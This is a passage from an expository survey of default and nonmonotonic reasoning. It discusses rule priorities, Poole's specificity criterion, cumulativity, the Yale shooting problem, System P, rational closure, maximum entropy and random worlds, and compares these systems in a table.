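Another approach is to rank the rules without changing them. The proof that every normal theory has an extension already constructs one by putting the rules in some order and repeatedly applying the earliest one that can be applied. Putting the penguin rule before the bird rule gives the extension in which Tweety does not fly. Antoniou (1999) distinguishes static priorities, which are fixed in advance, from dynamic ones, which the reasoner works out along with its other conclusions.

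Ranking two conflicting rules is not always enough. Suppose that birds in a zoo's polar house are typically penguins, and that Pip is a bird in the polar house. The penguin rule ranks first, then the bird rule, then the polar house rule. The reasoner does not yet believe that Pip is a penguin, so he skips the penguin rule and concludes that Pip flies. He then concludes that Pip is a penguin, but the penguin rule can no longer apply because it would contradict his belief that Pip flies. To avoid this, the polar house rule must also rank above the bird rule, even though it does not conflict with any other rule.

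In *On the Comparison of Theories*, Poole (1985) tried to determine from the knowledge itself which default is more specific. In his system, a default is an implication, such as Bird(Edna) → Flies(Edna), that a reasoner may assume if it is consistent with the facts. A set of these assumptions explains a conclusion if the set and the facts together imply it. Edna is an emu, so "birds fly" explains the conclusion that she flies, and "emus do not fly" explains the conclusion that she does not. To choose between them, Poole separates necessary facts, such as "all emus are birds", from contingent ones, such as "Edna is an emu", and asks what would happen if the contingent facts were different.

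Let N be the necessary facts. An explanation D₁ of g₁ is more general than an explanation D₂ of g₂ if there is a possible fact F such that

- F, N and D₁ together imply g₁
- F, N and D₂ together imply neither g₂ nor g₁.

Poole prefers D₂ if D₁ is more general than D₂ and the reverse is not true. If F is "Edna is a bird", the assumption about birds implies that she flies, while the assumption about emus implies nothing, so the explanation from "birds fly" is more general. The reverse is not true, because if F is "Edna is an emu", both explanations work. Poole therefore prefers the explanation from the assumption about emus, and concludes that Edna does not fly. The words "nor g₁" exclude cases in which F is the conclusion g₁ itself, which needs no explaining.

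The definition allows too many possible facts. Let F be "Edna is an emu or she does not fly". Given the assumption about emus, F implies that she does not fly. Given the assumption about birds, F implies neither that she flies nor that she does not. The explanation from emus then counts as more general too, so the two explanations tie. One way to get Poole's answer is to limit F to simple sentences, their negations, and conjunctions of these.

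Poole himself found a case that this restriction doesn't handle. Suppose that Edna is an emu and Fred is a university student. Students are typically adults and adults are typically employed, but students are typically not employed. A gambler wins a bet if Edna flies and Fred has a job, and loses it if neither is true. The more specific default takes precedence for Edna and for Fred separately, so the gambler should lose. But if F is "Edna is an emu and Fred has no job", the explanation for losing works and the one for winning does not, so the explanation for losing counts as more general. If F is "Edna is a bird and Fred is an adult", the reverse holds, so Poole's method ranks neither explanation above the other.

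Even so, Poole emphasised an advantage it has over semi-normal rules. A person can add a default about emus without editing the default about birds or even knowing it exists. He saw less of this advantage in McCarthy's abnormality predicate, which lets people state exceptions separately but still requires changing the general rule.

Neither priorities nor Poole's comparison helps with the dropouts. Both methods choose between conflicting conclusions, and no rule suggests that John is unemployed.

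### Adding a conclusion to the facts

If a reasoner concludes something and then learns that it is true, he should not have to give up his other conclusions. Logicians call this property cautious monotonicity. Nebel, Helmert and Wölfl (2008) illustrate it with a group of friends. If Clive normally goes when Mary goes, and John does too, then John should also normally go when both Mary and Clive go. Cautious monotonicity and the converse requirement, that adding a conclusion to the facts yields nothing new, together make up cumulativity.

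In 1989 the logician David Makinson showed that default logic is not cumulative. His example has no facts and two normal rules:

: Mp / p

p ∨ q : M¬p / ¬p.

The only extension is Th({p}). The reasoner applies the first rule, and p then blocks the second. If he guesses ¬p instead, he discards the first rule and cannot derive p ∨ q, which the second rule requires to support his guess.

Since p implies p ∨ q, the extension contains p ∨ q. If we add p ∨ q to the facts, Th({p}) is still an extension, but the second rule can now yield ¬p because its prerequisite no longer depends on p. This gives a second extension, Th({¬p, q}), so p is no longer a sceptical consequence.

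Another theory, from Nebel and colleagues, has three normal rules of the forms "a, so typically g", "g, so typically b" and "b, so typically not g". For example, people who speak at astronomy conferences are typically astronomers, astronomers typically have doctorates, and people with doctorates typically are not astronomers. If all the reasoner knows about Nora is that she is speaking at such a conference, he concludes that she is an astronomer and has a doctorate. If he then reads in the programme that she has a doctorate, a second extension appears in which she is not an astronomer. A sceptical reasoner then no longer concludes that she is an astronomer, although he has only learned something he had already inferred.

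A credulous reasoner who has settled on one extension loses nothing when one of its members becomes a fact, because the extension remains an extension. But the new fact can create additional extensions, so a program that stores its conclusions as facts to avoid deriving them again may change its answers.

The labels in Brewka's cumulative default logic solve the storage problem. In Makinson's example, the reasoner stores p ∨ q with the label {p}, the assumption behind it, and cannot then use it to argue for ¬p, because ¬p contradicts the label. Storing the conclusion as the rule : Mp / p ∨ q has the same effect in Reiter's logic.

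But the news about Nora's doctorate comes from a conference programme and does not depend on any assumption that she is an astronomer, so it has no label. Delgrande and Schaub note that without the label the second extension returns. For news like this, someone has to add a priority or an exception, such as "people with doctorates who are not speaking at astronomy conferences". People can see without such help that a doctorate is no evidence against Nora being an astronomer, so this is a failure of the logic.

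### A Swede or a Japanese

Default rules can also give too little. In an example from *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, most Swedes are blond and most Japanese have black hair. Nobody is both Swedish and Japanese, and nobody has both colours of hair. We learn that Boris is a Swede or a Japanese, but not which. It seems rational to conclude that his hair is blond or black. The rules are

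Swede(x) : M Blond(x) / Blond(x)

Japanese(x) : M Black(x) / Black(x).

The reasoner has derived neither Swede(Boris) nor Japanese(Boris), so neither rule applies, and the only extension contains just the consequences of the facts.

A third rule would supply the conclusion:

Swede(x) ∨ Japanese(x) : M(Blond(x) ∨ Black(x)) / Blond(x) ∨ Black(x).

This is only a partial fix, because each combination of nationalities needs its own rule, and ten nationalities give 1,013 combinations of two or more. If we then learn that Boris has black hair, we would like to conclude that he is Japanese, which takes another rule.

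Failing to draw one conclusion can also lead a reasoner to draw a wrong one. Suppose a visitor hears a bird behind a wall and knows that it is a penguin or an ostrich. His defaults are that birds fly, penguins do not, and ostriches do not. He cannot apply the penguin rule or the ostrich rule, because he has established neither prerequisite. He has established that it is a bird, so he concludes that it flies.

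The missing conclusions about Boris become available if the defaults have no prerequisites:

: M(Swede(x) → Blond(x)) / Swede(x) → Blond(x)

: M(Japanese(x) → Black(x)) / Japanese(x) → Black(x).

The reasoner can assume both implications about Boris and argue by cases that his hair is blond or black. If the reasoner learns that Boris's hair is black, it can conclude that he is not blond, so not a Swede, and therefore Japanese. These rules are normal and correspond to Poole's defaults, which also allow contraposition.

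Not every default is plausible in reverse. For example, people typically have not been to space. If this default is written as an implication, a reasoner who knows only that Yuri Gagarin has been to space can conclude that he is not a person. Disjunctive default logic, one of the variants that Antoniou surveys, avoids this by keeping the prerequisites and changing the disjunction so that each extension must contain one of the alternatives. If Boris is Swedish or Japanese, he is a blond Swede in one extension and a black-haired Japanese in another, so it is a sceptical consequence that his hair is blond or black. But learning that his hair is black does not show that he is Japanese, because he is still an untypical Swede in one extension.

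People draw the conclusion about Boris from the two statements about hair without further information, so by the same test the logic is at fault. *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* agrees that the conclusion is rational, but argues that a logic of autoepistemic statements *should not* deliver it. The statement "If I believe that he is a Swede, then he is blond unless I believe otherwise" does not apply to a man whose nationality I do not know. On this view, the mistake was to use such a statement to represent "most Swedes are blond".

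### The Yale shooting problem

The example that most damaged the reputation of nonmonotonic logic concerns time. Researchers had long hoped that defaults would solve the frame problem, which is how to describe what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Mott called this the aim of such logics. In Lifschitz's example, from *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Alice is in a room and Bob enters it. By common sense, Alice is still there, but this does not follow from "Alice was in the room" and "anyone who enters is in the room afterwards". Adding a default that things stay as they are seemed to be enough to draw the conclusion.

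Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this hope on a very small story. Both were at Yale, and Drew McDermott had himself helped to invent nonmonotonic logic. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a man, whom later writers call Fred. The facts are:

1. Fred is alive at the start.
2. The gun is loaded after anyone loads it.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, Fred is dead afterwards, and the shooting is abnormal with respect to his staying alive.
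4. Whatever is true before an event is still true after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

The only default is that nothing is abnormal:

: M ¬Ab(f, e, s) / ¬Ab(f, e, s),

where Ab(f, e, s) means that event e in situation s is abnormal with respect to fact f. There are four situations: S₀ at the start, S₁ after the loading, S₂ after the wait and S₃ after the shot. The theory has two extensions.

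| Extension | S₀ | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ | What is abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intended | alive | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | the shot, with respect to Fred's being alive |
| unintended | alive | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | the wait, with respect to the gun's being loaded |

The reasoner reaches the intended extension by working forwards in time. He assumes that the wait is normal, so the gun is still loaded in S₂, and deduces that the shot is abnormal and kills Fred.

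To reach the other extension, the reasoner starts at the end and assumes that the shot is normal, which means that Fred survives. By fact 3, the gun was then not loaded in S₂. But it was loaded in S₁, so by fact 4 the wait must have been abnormal. Nothing in the story unloads the gun, but the reasoner's assumption that Fred survived leads him to infer that it became unloaded.

Each extension has one abnormality, so the default gives no reason to choose between them. A sceptical reasoner can conclude only that Fred is alive or dead at the end. Hanks and McDermott were surprised that a single rule could conflict with itself, because in the usual examples of multiple extensions, such as the Nixon example, two rules plainly contradict each other. They got the same result with circumscription, McDermott's own logic, and a different way of representing time.

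Hanks and McDermott considered Reiter's suggestion that a reasoner should simply choose an extension and work within it unworkable. They argued that there is no general procedure for isolating one extension, and that a logic that gives an unintuitive extension alongside an intuitive one does not represent the problem adequately. They concluded that the logics they had tested were "inherently incapable" of this kind of default reasoning. *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987) is the revised journal version of their paper. According to Leora Morgenstern, in *Nonmonotonic Logics*, ruling out such unexpected extensions became a central research topic and led to new theories of causation and explanation.

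Two proposals were already in circulation when the paper appeared. Yoav Shoham suggested preferring the extension in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which is the one where Fred dies. Lifschitz devised a form of circumscription that could express the same preference. Both proposals handled the example, but Hanks and McDermott argued that if someone has to specify a new preference for each kind of problem, "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion", and the logic merely restates it. They also pointed out that the preference is not always right, since a gun that has lain around for several years may well no longer be loaded. The preference also does badly at explaining the past. If a woman parks her car on Monday and finds it gone on Friday, it implies that the car disappeared just before she looked.

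Lifschitz later objected that Hanks and McDermott had not tested the rule that Reiter proposed for the frame problem in 1980. Reiter's "frame default" has a prerequisite and does not mention abnormality. For Fred and the gun, two of its instances are

Alive₂ : M Alive₃ / Alive₃

Loaded₁ : M Loaded₂ / Loaded₂,

where the numbers refer to the situations.

Changing the default does not by itself rule out the unintended extension in which Fred survives. Suppose the effect of the shot is still an implication, Loaded₂ → ¬Alive₃. A reasoner who guesses that Fred survives can use the frame default to carry "alive" forward from S₀ to S₃. From Alive₃ and the implication he deduces ¬Loaded₂, which blocks the default that the gun stays loaded. Everything in his guess has support, so it is still an extension.

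It disappears if the effect of the shot is a rule of inference that works in one direction only:

Loaded₂ : / ¬Alive₃.

The reasoner can no longer infer from Fred's survival that the gun is unloaded, and has no other grounds for inferring it. So the frame default gives Loaded₂, and the new rule then gives ¬Alive₃. The theory therefore has only the intended extension. Lifschitz reports that researchers began to write effects as one-way rules while adapting default theories to logic programs, which do not allow implications as axioms.

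One-way rules bring back the difficulty with Boris. Suppose someone shoots at Fred in S₀, and the reasoner is not told whether the gun is loaded. He has not derived that it is, so he cannot apply the rule about shooting, and he concludes from the frame default that Fred survives. Adding the rules : M Loaded₀ / Loaded₀ and : M ¬Loaded₀ / ¬Loaded₀ fixes this by making him consider both cases. Fred then dies in one extension and survives in the other, which is all the given information supports.

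The Yale shooting problem is mostly a fault in how people wrote the knowledge down. "If the gun is loaded, Fred dies" is true as an implication, but it leaves out that loaded guns cause deaths and survival does not unload guns, which everyone who hears the story knows. Reiter's logic can express the difference, so calling it "inherently incapable" was too strong. Hanks and McDermott were right, though, that a general preference for normality would not supply the direction of causation. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński similarly say in their survey that adding a rule of persistence is "not nearly enough" to solve the problems of reasoning about action.

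Some researchers gave up defaults for this purpose. In *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, Schubert (1990) used ordinary logic to deduce what stays the same in worlds where the actions are fully specified. The method relies on axioms that list the possible explanations for each kind of change. For the gun, the axiom might be that if it was loaded before an event and is not loaded afterwards, the event was an unloading or a shot. Waiting is neither, so the gun is still loaded after a wait. The axiom has to list every possible explanation, so if someone later discovers that damp also disables the gun, they must replace the axiom.

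Such axioms are easy to write when each action has a few direct effects, and harder when those effects cause others. Lifschitz's example is the RCS Advisor, a program described in 2001 that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in orbit after several parts of its control system had failed. Flipping a switch directly changed only the switch's position, and everything else followed from the wiring and plumbing. The programmers described those connections with one-way rules and used a version of Reiter's frame default for whatever stayed the same.

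## Reading "birds fly" as high probability

Probability resolves the conflict between the rules about birds and penguins, where default logic favors neither rule. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 birds fly, and that ten of the 1,000 are penguins, none of which flies. Then P(flies|bird) is 0.95 and P(flies|bird and penguin) is 0. Probability needs no extra rule to favor the more specific information, because a conditional probability takes account of everything it is conditioned on.

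Using a proportion as the probability for an individual is a further step, which philosophers call direct inference. In 1949 Hans Reichenbach advised taking the proportion from the narrowest class that contains the individual and has suitable statistics. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, show how this advice can fail. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, he also belongs to the class consisting of Tweety and the 50 flightless birds. That class is narrower than the class of birds, and at most one of its members flies, so Reichenbach's advice gives Tweety at most a 2 per cent chance of flying. Narrow classes can also have poor statistics. Suppose we know that 70 to 80 per cent of birds chirp, but only that between 0 and 99 per cent of magpies do. It seems wrong to discard the first figure for the second just because the bird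 is a magpie. Reichenbach's advice works in the penguin example because penguins are a natural class with an exact figure.

### Probabilities close to 1

"Birds fly" does not specify a probability, and no particular number seems right. In a 1975 book, the philosopher Ernest Adams developed a way to avoid choosing one for ordinary "if" sentences, and the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Hector Geffner later applied it to defaults. On this account, the default A ⇒ B, "if A, then normally B", means that P(B|A) can be as close to 1 as one likes. This makes precise the fifth use on McCarthy's list, where some probabilities count as infinitesimally close to one.

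Lehmann and Magidor (1992), in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, give Adams's definition of what follows from a set D of defaults. D entails A ⇒ B if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that

P(B|A) ≥ 1 − ε in every probability distribution where each default in D has a conditional probability of at least 1 − δ.

However close to certain we require the conclusion to be, we can guarantee it by requiring the premises to be close enough to certain. The definition covers only distributions that give the "if" part of each default a positive probability.

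A set of defaults is consistent if, for every ε > 0, some distribution gives all of them a probability of at least 1 − ε. Bird ⇒ Flies and Bird ⇒ ¬Flies are inconsistent because their probabilities add up to 1. Bacchus and colleagues point out that a user of default logic can adopt both of the corresponding rules, because the logic does not define what it means for two rules to contradict each other.

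Bird ⇒ Flies and Penguin ⇒ ¬Flies are consistent even if every penguin is a bird, but only because penguins can be rare. If at most a fraction δ of birds are flightless, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of penguins are flightless, then penguins make up at most δ/(1 − δ) of all birds. This bound approaches zero as δ does, so the two defaults entail Bird ⇒ ¬Penguin.

A conditional probability also differs from the probability of a classical conditional. "If it is a penguin, it flies", read as Penguin → Flies, is true of the 990 birds that are not penguins, so its probability is 0.99, although P(flies|penguin) is 0. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, use this difference to criticise the older logics. "If it is a penguin, it normally flies" should imply "normally, if it is a penguin, it flies", but not the other way round. In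 autoepistemic logic, the natural translations are

Penguin ∧ M Flies → Flies

M(Penguin → Flies) → (Penguin → Flies),

and there the second implies the first, so the implication runs in the wrong direction.

### System P

Kraus and colleagues did not start from probability. They asked which rules any sensible way of drawing defeasible conclusions should obey, and arrived at a set that they called System P:

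- **Reflexivity.** A ⇒ A.
- **Left logical equivalence.** If A and A′ are logically equivalent, then from A ⇒ C derive A′ ⇒ C.
- **Right weakening.** If B logically implies C, then from A ⇒ B derive A ⇒ C.
- **And.** From A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C derive A ⇒ B ∧ C.
- **Or.** From A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C derive A ∨ B ⇒ C.
- **Cautious monotonicity.** From A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C derive A ∧ B ⇒ C.

Cautious monotonicity, which default logic violates, gives priority to the more specific default. From Penguin ⇒ Bird and Penguin ⇒ ¬Flies we can derive Penguin ∧ Bird ⇒ ¬Flies, and no rule lets us derive Penguin ∧ Bird ⇒ Flies. Penguin ⇒ Bird can itself be a default with exceptions.

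System P also lets us conclude by default that Boris, who is either a Swede or a Japanese, has blond or black hair. Right weakening turns Swede ⇒ Blond into Swede ⇒ Blond ∨ Black, and Japanese ⇒ Black into Japanese ⇒ Blond ∨ Black. The Or rule then gives Swede ∨ Japanese ⇒ Blond ∨ Black. The same rule lets a visitor who hears a bird behind a wall, and knows only that it is a penguin or an ostrich, conclude that it does not fly.

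Kraus and colleagues concede that Or fails on one reading of a default. Let A ⇒ C mean "if all I know is A, it is sensible to suppose C", and suppose I would not normally know whether A is true. Learning either that A is true or that A is false would then suggest that something unusual was going on, but knowing only that A is one or the other would not. They would write such a default with an explicit knowledge operator in front of A. Since Reiter's rules depend on what the reasoner believes, this supports the view in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* that default logic should not deliver the conclusion about Boris.

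System P does not let us chain A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C to get A ⇒ C. For example, we cannot derive "dropouts are typically employed" from "dropouts are typically adults" and "adults are typically employed". This is right as far as probability goes, since dropouts could be a small and mostly unemployed minority of adults. A chaining rule would also restore full monotonicity. Reflexivity and right weakening give A ∧ B ⇒ A for any B, and chaining this with A ⇒ C would give A ∧ B ⇒ C.

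For a finite and consistent set of defaults, a default is derivable from the set in System P exactly when the set entails it in Adams's sense. Adams proved this, and Lehmann and Magidor give another proof. To show that every derivable default is entailed, one checks that each rule preserves high probability. For the converse, suppose that A ⇒ B is not derivable. Lehmann and Magidor show that some finite ranking of worlds by normality, like Boutilier's, makes every default in the set true but not A ⇒ B. They turn the ranking into probabilities by giving each level ε times the total weight of the next more normal level, divided equally among its members. As ε shrinks, the most normal worlds where a default's "if" part holds take up nearly all of the probability of that "if" part, so the conditional probability of each default in the set approaches 1. But B is false in at least one of the most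 normal worlds where A is true, so P(B|A) does not approach 1.

The inferences in System P are therefore valid whether "birds fly" means that birds very probably fly or that the most normal birds do, so people can accept them without choosing between the two readings.

### Errors at ordinary probabilities

Real proportions do not approach 1, so it matters how quickly the rules lose accuracy when the probabilities are fixed. Let P(C|A) ≥ 1 − ε and P(B|A) ≥ 1 − δ.

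**And.** Among the cases where A holds, C fails in at most a fraction ε and B in at most δ, so the cases where either fails make up at most ε + δ. Hence P(B ∧ C|A) ≥ 1 − ε − δ. If 95 per cent of birds fly and 90 per cent build nests, at least 85 per cent do both.

**Cautious monotonicity.** P(¬C|A ∧ B) equals P(B ∧ ¬C|A)/P(B|A). The numerator is at most ε and the denominator is at least 1 − δ, so P(C|A ∧ B) ≥ 1 − ε/(1 − δ). Suppose that when Linda comes to a party, the party is great with probability 0.95 and Steve also comes with probability 0.8. When both come, the party is great with probability at least 1 − 0.05/0.8, or 0.9375.

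For the **Or** rule, the premises are P(C|A) ≥ 1 − ε and P(C|B) ≥ 1 − δ. The probability that A or B holds and C fails is at most εP(A) + δP(B), which is at most (ε + δ)P(A ∨ B). So P(C|A ∨ B) ≥ 1 − ε − δ. If each premise has a probability of 0.95, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.90.

Gilio (2000), in *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P*, calculated the best possible bound for each rule. The bounds for And and cautious monotonicity are exact. For Or, the error is (ε + δ − 2εδ)/(1 − εδ), slightly smaller than the sum ε + δ, which raises the lower bound from 0.90 to about 0.905.

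Gilio's example about Linda and Steve also shows how the lower bound on a conclusion's probability can fall over several steps of inference. If both of them come, the party is not noisy with probability at least 0.9, and a party that is not noisy is not great with probability at least 0.8. The example's defaults entail that Linda normally stays away, because parties with her tend to be both not noisy and great, which is rare. Gilio's chain of inferences puts the probability that she stays away at no less than 0.47, which would hardly justify "normally".

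A more direct calculation gives a tighter bound. When Linda comes, the probability that Steve also comes and the party is quiet is at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the probability that the party is both quiet and great is at least 0.67. At most 20 per cent of all parties are both quiet and great. Linda therefore comes to at most 0.2/0.67, or about 30 per cent, of all parties and stays away from at least 70 per cent. Gilio's bounds are the best possible for each rule alone, but applying several rules in sequence can lose information in the premises.

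### Green birds

System P is cautious enough that we cannot derive Bird ∧ Green ⇒ Flies from Bird ⇒ Flies. Green birds could be rare and all flightless, like the kakapo of New Zealand, however close P(flies|bird) is to 1. In Reiter's and Moore's logics, we can conclude that a green bird flies if we know of nothing to the contrary.

The same difficulty arises with any further fact about Tweety. On this reading, someone who knows only that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird bought on a Tuesday cannot conclude that Tweety flies. Even "robins are birds" and "birds fly" do not entail that robins fly.

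No extra rule of the same kind would help, because adding defaults to a set never removes any of the set's consequences. Under Adams's definition, a conclusion must hold in all distributions that fit the defaults, just as a classical consequence must hold in all interpretations that fit the premises. But a reasoner who concludes that green birds fly must be ready to withdraw that conclusion if he learns the default that green birds do not fly. He therefore has to assume something about the distribution that his defaults do not imply. Minsky's objection to classical logic also applies to Adams's definition, with defaults in place of facts.

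Lehmann and Magidor thought that such a reasoner should satisfy a principle they called rational monotonicity: if A ⇒ C holds and A ⇒ ¬B does not, then A ∧ B ⇒ C holds. For example, birds fly and nothing suggests that they are typically not green, so green birds fly. Because the principle depends on which defaults are absent, more than one set of defaults can contain the given ones and obey it. Lehmann and Magidor proved that the conclusions common to all such sets are exactly those of System P, so drawing any further conclusions requires choosing among the sets.

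The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rational monotonicity as controversial and cites a counterexample by Stalnaker. In it, we believe that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French, and then hear that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots. We still believe that Satie was French, but now allow that Verdi may have been too. If we then hear that Verdi and Satie were also compatriots, rational monotonicity requires us to keep believing that Satie was French. Stalnaker thought that all three might just as well be Italian. One could reply that only one of our original beliefs is wrong if all three were French, while two are wrong if all three were Italian, but it is not obvious that a reasoner must count mistakes this way.

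### Rational closure and System Z

Lehmann and Magidor chose the set that treats every case as being as normal as the defaults allow, and called it the rational closure. Pearl's System Z, his version of the same construction, sorts cases by how exceptional they are.

First, replace each default A ⇒ B with the classical conditional A → B. A sentence is exceptional if these conditionals together imply that it is false. Next, keep only the defaults whose "if" part is exceptional, and repeat the test with those. Continue until the set stops shrinking. The rank of a sentence is the number of rounds of discarding needed before it is no longer exceptional. The rational closure contains A ⇒ B when the rank of A is lower than the rank of A ∧ ¬B. (It also contains A ⇒ B when A remains exceptional throughout, as an impossible sentence does.)

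Suppose the defaults are Bird ⇒ Flies, Bird ⇒ Wings, Penguin ⇒ Bird and Penguin ⇒ ¬Flies. Read as material conditionals, they rule out penguins but allow birds, so "penguin" is exceptional and "bird" is not. Only the two defaults about penguins remain after the first round. Those two allow penguins, so no defaults remain after the second.

| Case | Rank |
|---|---|
| green bird that flies | 0 |
| green bird that does not fly | 1 |
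| flightless penguin with wings | 1 |
| flightless penguin without wings | 1 |
| penguin that flies | 2 |

The least exceptional green birds fly, so we conclude that green birds fly. The least exceptional penguins do not fly, and neither do the least exceptional black penguins. But penguins with wings have the same rank as penguins without them, because the first round removed the default about wings along with the one about flying. We therefore cannot conclude that penguins have wings. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the drowning problem. Default logic does not have this problem, because its rule about wings applies to penguins as it does to other birds.

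Lehmann and Magidor defended the result with another example, in which most Swedes are blond and tall, and Jon is a short Swede. Rational closure supports no conclusion about his hair. They argued that this is the only sensible policy when one can add defaults but not cancel inferences. If we assumed that short Swedes were blond and then found that only half of them were, we could not correct the assumption by adding "short Swedes are typically not blond", because that would be false too.

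This defence explains why caution is useful, but in rational closure the caution also affects ordinary cases. On the high-probability reading, "birds are typically not robins" is true, because few birds are robins. Adding it to Bird ⇒ Flies and Robin ⇒ Bird makes robins exceptional, and flying and flightless robins then have the same rank, so we can no longer conclude that robins fly. The same goes for eagles and sparrows, so a reasoner who learns that a species is rare among birds can infer less about it.

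The effect is welcome for the dropouts. Rational closure allows chaining for cases that are not exceptional, so from Dropout ⇒ Adult and Adult ⇒ Employed we conclude that dropouts are employed. Adding "adults are typically not dropouts" makes dropouts exceptional and blocks that conclusion. But the robin and dropout examples have the same form, so neither rational closure nor default logic can keep one conclusion and drop the other without more information.

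Rational closure does improve on default logic in other respects. A black-haired Swede has rank 1 and a black-haired Japanese person has rank 0, so if Boris has black hair, we conclude that he is Japanese. A Quaker Republican is exceptional, so we draw no conclusion about whether he is a pacifist, as Reiter and Criscuolo wanted. Computation is also easier. Deciding whether a default belongs to the rational closure of n defaults takes on the order of n² tests of classical consistency, whereas reasoning in default logic is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

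### Maximum entropy

Another way to choose among distributions is to take the one that assumes least beyond the defaults. The entropy of a distribution that gives probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to n possibilities is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

The entropy of a probability distribution is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. Moisés Goldszmidt, Paul Morris and Pearl proposed in 1990 that a reasoner should use the distribution with the highest entropy among those that give each default a probability of at least 1 − δ. The reasoner then concludes B from A if P(B|A) approaches 1 as δ approaches 0.

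This method supports the conclusion that penguins have wings. The constraint on wings concerns birds in general, so making wings more or less common among penguins than among other birds would lower the entropy without helping to satisfy any constraint. P(wings|penguin) therefore equals P(wings|bird) in the chosen distribution. For the same reason, the method supports the conclusions that short Swedes are blond and that robins fly, even if "birds are typically not robins" is among the defaults.

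Sometimes this permits too many conclusions. Suppose we add that birds typically nest in trees. The method then infers that penguins nest in trees as readily as it infers that they have wings, although people would guess that a bird that cannot fly nests on the ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a proposal by Robert Koons that causal relations should decide such cases, so that an exceptional animal does not inherit properties causally connected to the one it lacks. A list of defaults does not contain this causal information, so both rational closure and maximum entropy treat wings and nests alike.

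### Random worlds

Bacchus and colleagues derive similar conclusions by counting. They write "birds fly" as a statement that the proportion of birds that fly is approximately 1, and allow exact facts and other statistics alongside it. Their random-worlds method then works as follows:

1. Fix a number N of individuals, and list every possible world, meaning every way of deciding which individuals have which properties and which individual each name refers to.
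2. Treat all these worlds as equally likely.
3. Discard the worlds where something in the knowledge base is false.
4. Take the fraction of the remaining worlds where the conclusion is true.
5. Find the limit of this fraction as N grows, with "approximately" becoming ever more exact.

If 80 per cent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and all we know about Eric is that he has jaundice, the method gives a probability of 0.8 that he has hepatitis. In the remaining worlds, the name "Eric" is equally likely to refer to any of the patients with jaundice.

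The method handles green birds because there are far more ways to spread a colour evenly than unevenly. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 out of 100 birds, but only about 10¹³ ways to choose ten. The number of worlds with given proportions grows roughly like e to the power NH, where H is the entropy of those proportions. When N is large, almost all the remaining worlds have proportions close to those with the highest entropy, and in those worlds about as many green birds fly as other birds. Grove, Halpern and Koller studied this connection between counting worlds and entropy in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* (1994). Bacchus and colleagues use it for knowledge bases whose predicates each describe one individual at a time, such as "is a bird", and show that the system of Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl fits inside theirs.

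The method combines statistics, so it also gives an answer where Reichenbach's advice does not. In one example, Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Heart disease affects 15 per cent of people with high cholesterol and 9 per cent of heavy smokers. Neither class contains the other, so a system that looks for the single right class may give only the range 0 to 1 for Fred's risk.

Bacchus and colleagues expect a reasonable combination of the two figures, but the result depends heavily on what else is in the knowledge base. If it contains nothing else, the distribution with the highest entropy gives Fred a risk of about 5 per cent, lower than either figure. This is because, in that distribution, half of the people who neither smoke nor have high cholesterol get heart disease, so both traits appear to protect him. If we add that 5 per cent of all people get it, Fred's risk rises to about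 25 per cent. A doctor would take the overall rate for granted, but someone using the method has to remember to include it.

Treating all worlds as equally likely also prevents the method from learning a default from examples. Suppose the knowledge base records only that each of 100 named birds flies. The next bird flies in exactly half of the worlds consistent with this information, so the 100 observations don't change the probability that it flies. Someone therefore has to supply "birds fly" before the method can use it. Bacchus and colleagues consider learning important but concentrate on drawing conclusions about individuals from statistics.

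### The systems compared

The table applies the same tests to each system, without letting anyone add exceptions or priorities. Default logic uses normal rules, and autoepistemic logic uses Konolige's translation of them; the reasoner draws only sceptical conclusions. The tests are:

- **Specificity.** Penguins do not fly, although birds do and both statements are defaults.
- **Disjunction.** Boris, who is a Swede or a Japanese, has blond or black hair.
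- **Irrelevance.** Green birds fly.
- **Chaining.** Dropouts are employed, because they are adults. A "yes" here is not always welcome.
- **Cumulativity.** Learning something that one had already concluded changes no other conclusion.

An autoepistemic reasoner would pass the disjunction test by arguing by cases if his premises began with "Swede" instead of "L Swede". Default logic fails only half of cumulativity; Kraus and colleagues report Makinson's proof that it satisfies the other half. Adding a conclusion to the premises can therefore remove other conclusions but never produce new ones. The probabilistic systems satisfy both halves because high conditional probabilities obey the bounds for And, Or and cautious monotonicity under any distribution.

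| System | Specificity | Disjunction | Irrelevance | Chaining | Cumulativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default logic | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Autoepistemic logic | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| System P | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Rational closure, System Z | yes | yes | yes, unless the case is exceptional | yes, unless the case is exceptional | yes |
| Maximum entropy, random worlds | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

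## Can rules without numbers say what to believe?

Reiter's default rule about birds is the same whether 60 per cent of birds fly or 99.9 per cent do. Researchers who favour probability object that a reasoner with only such rules cannot tell strong evidence from weak, or see that the risk of error grows with each new conclusion and that some errors would do far more harm than others.

### Strong and weak defaults

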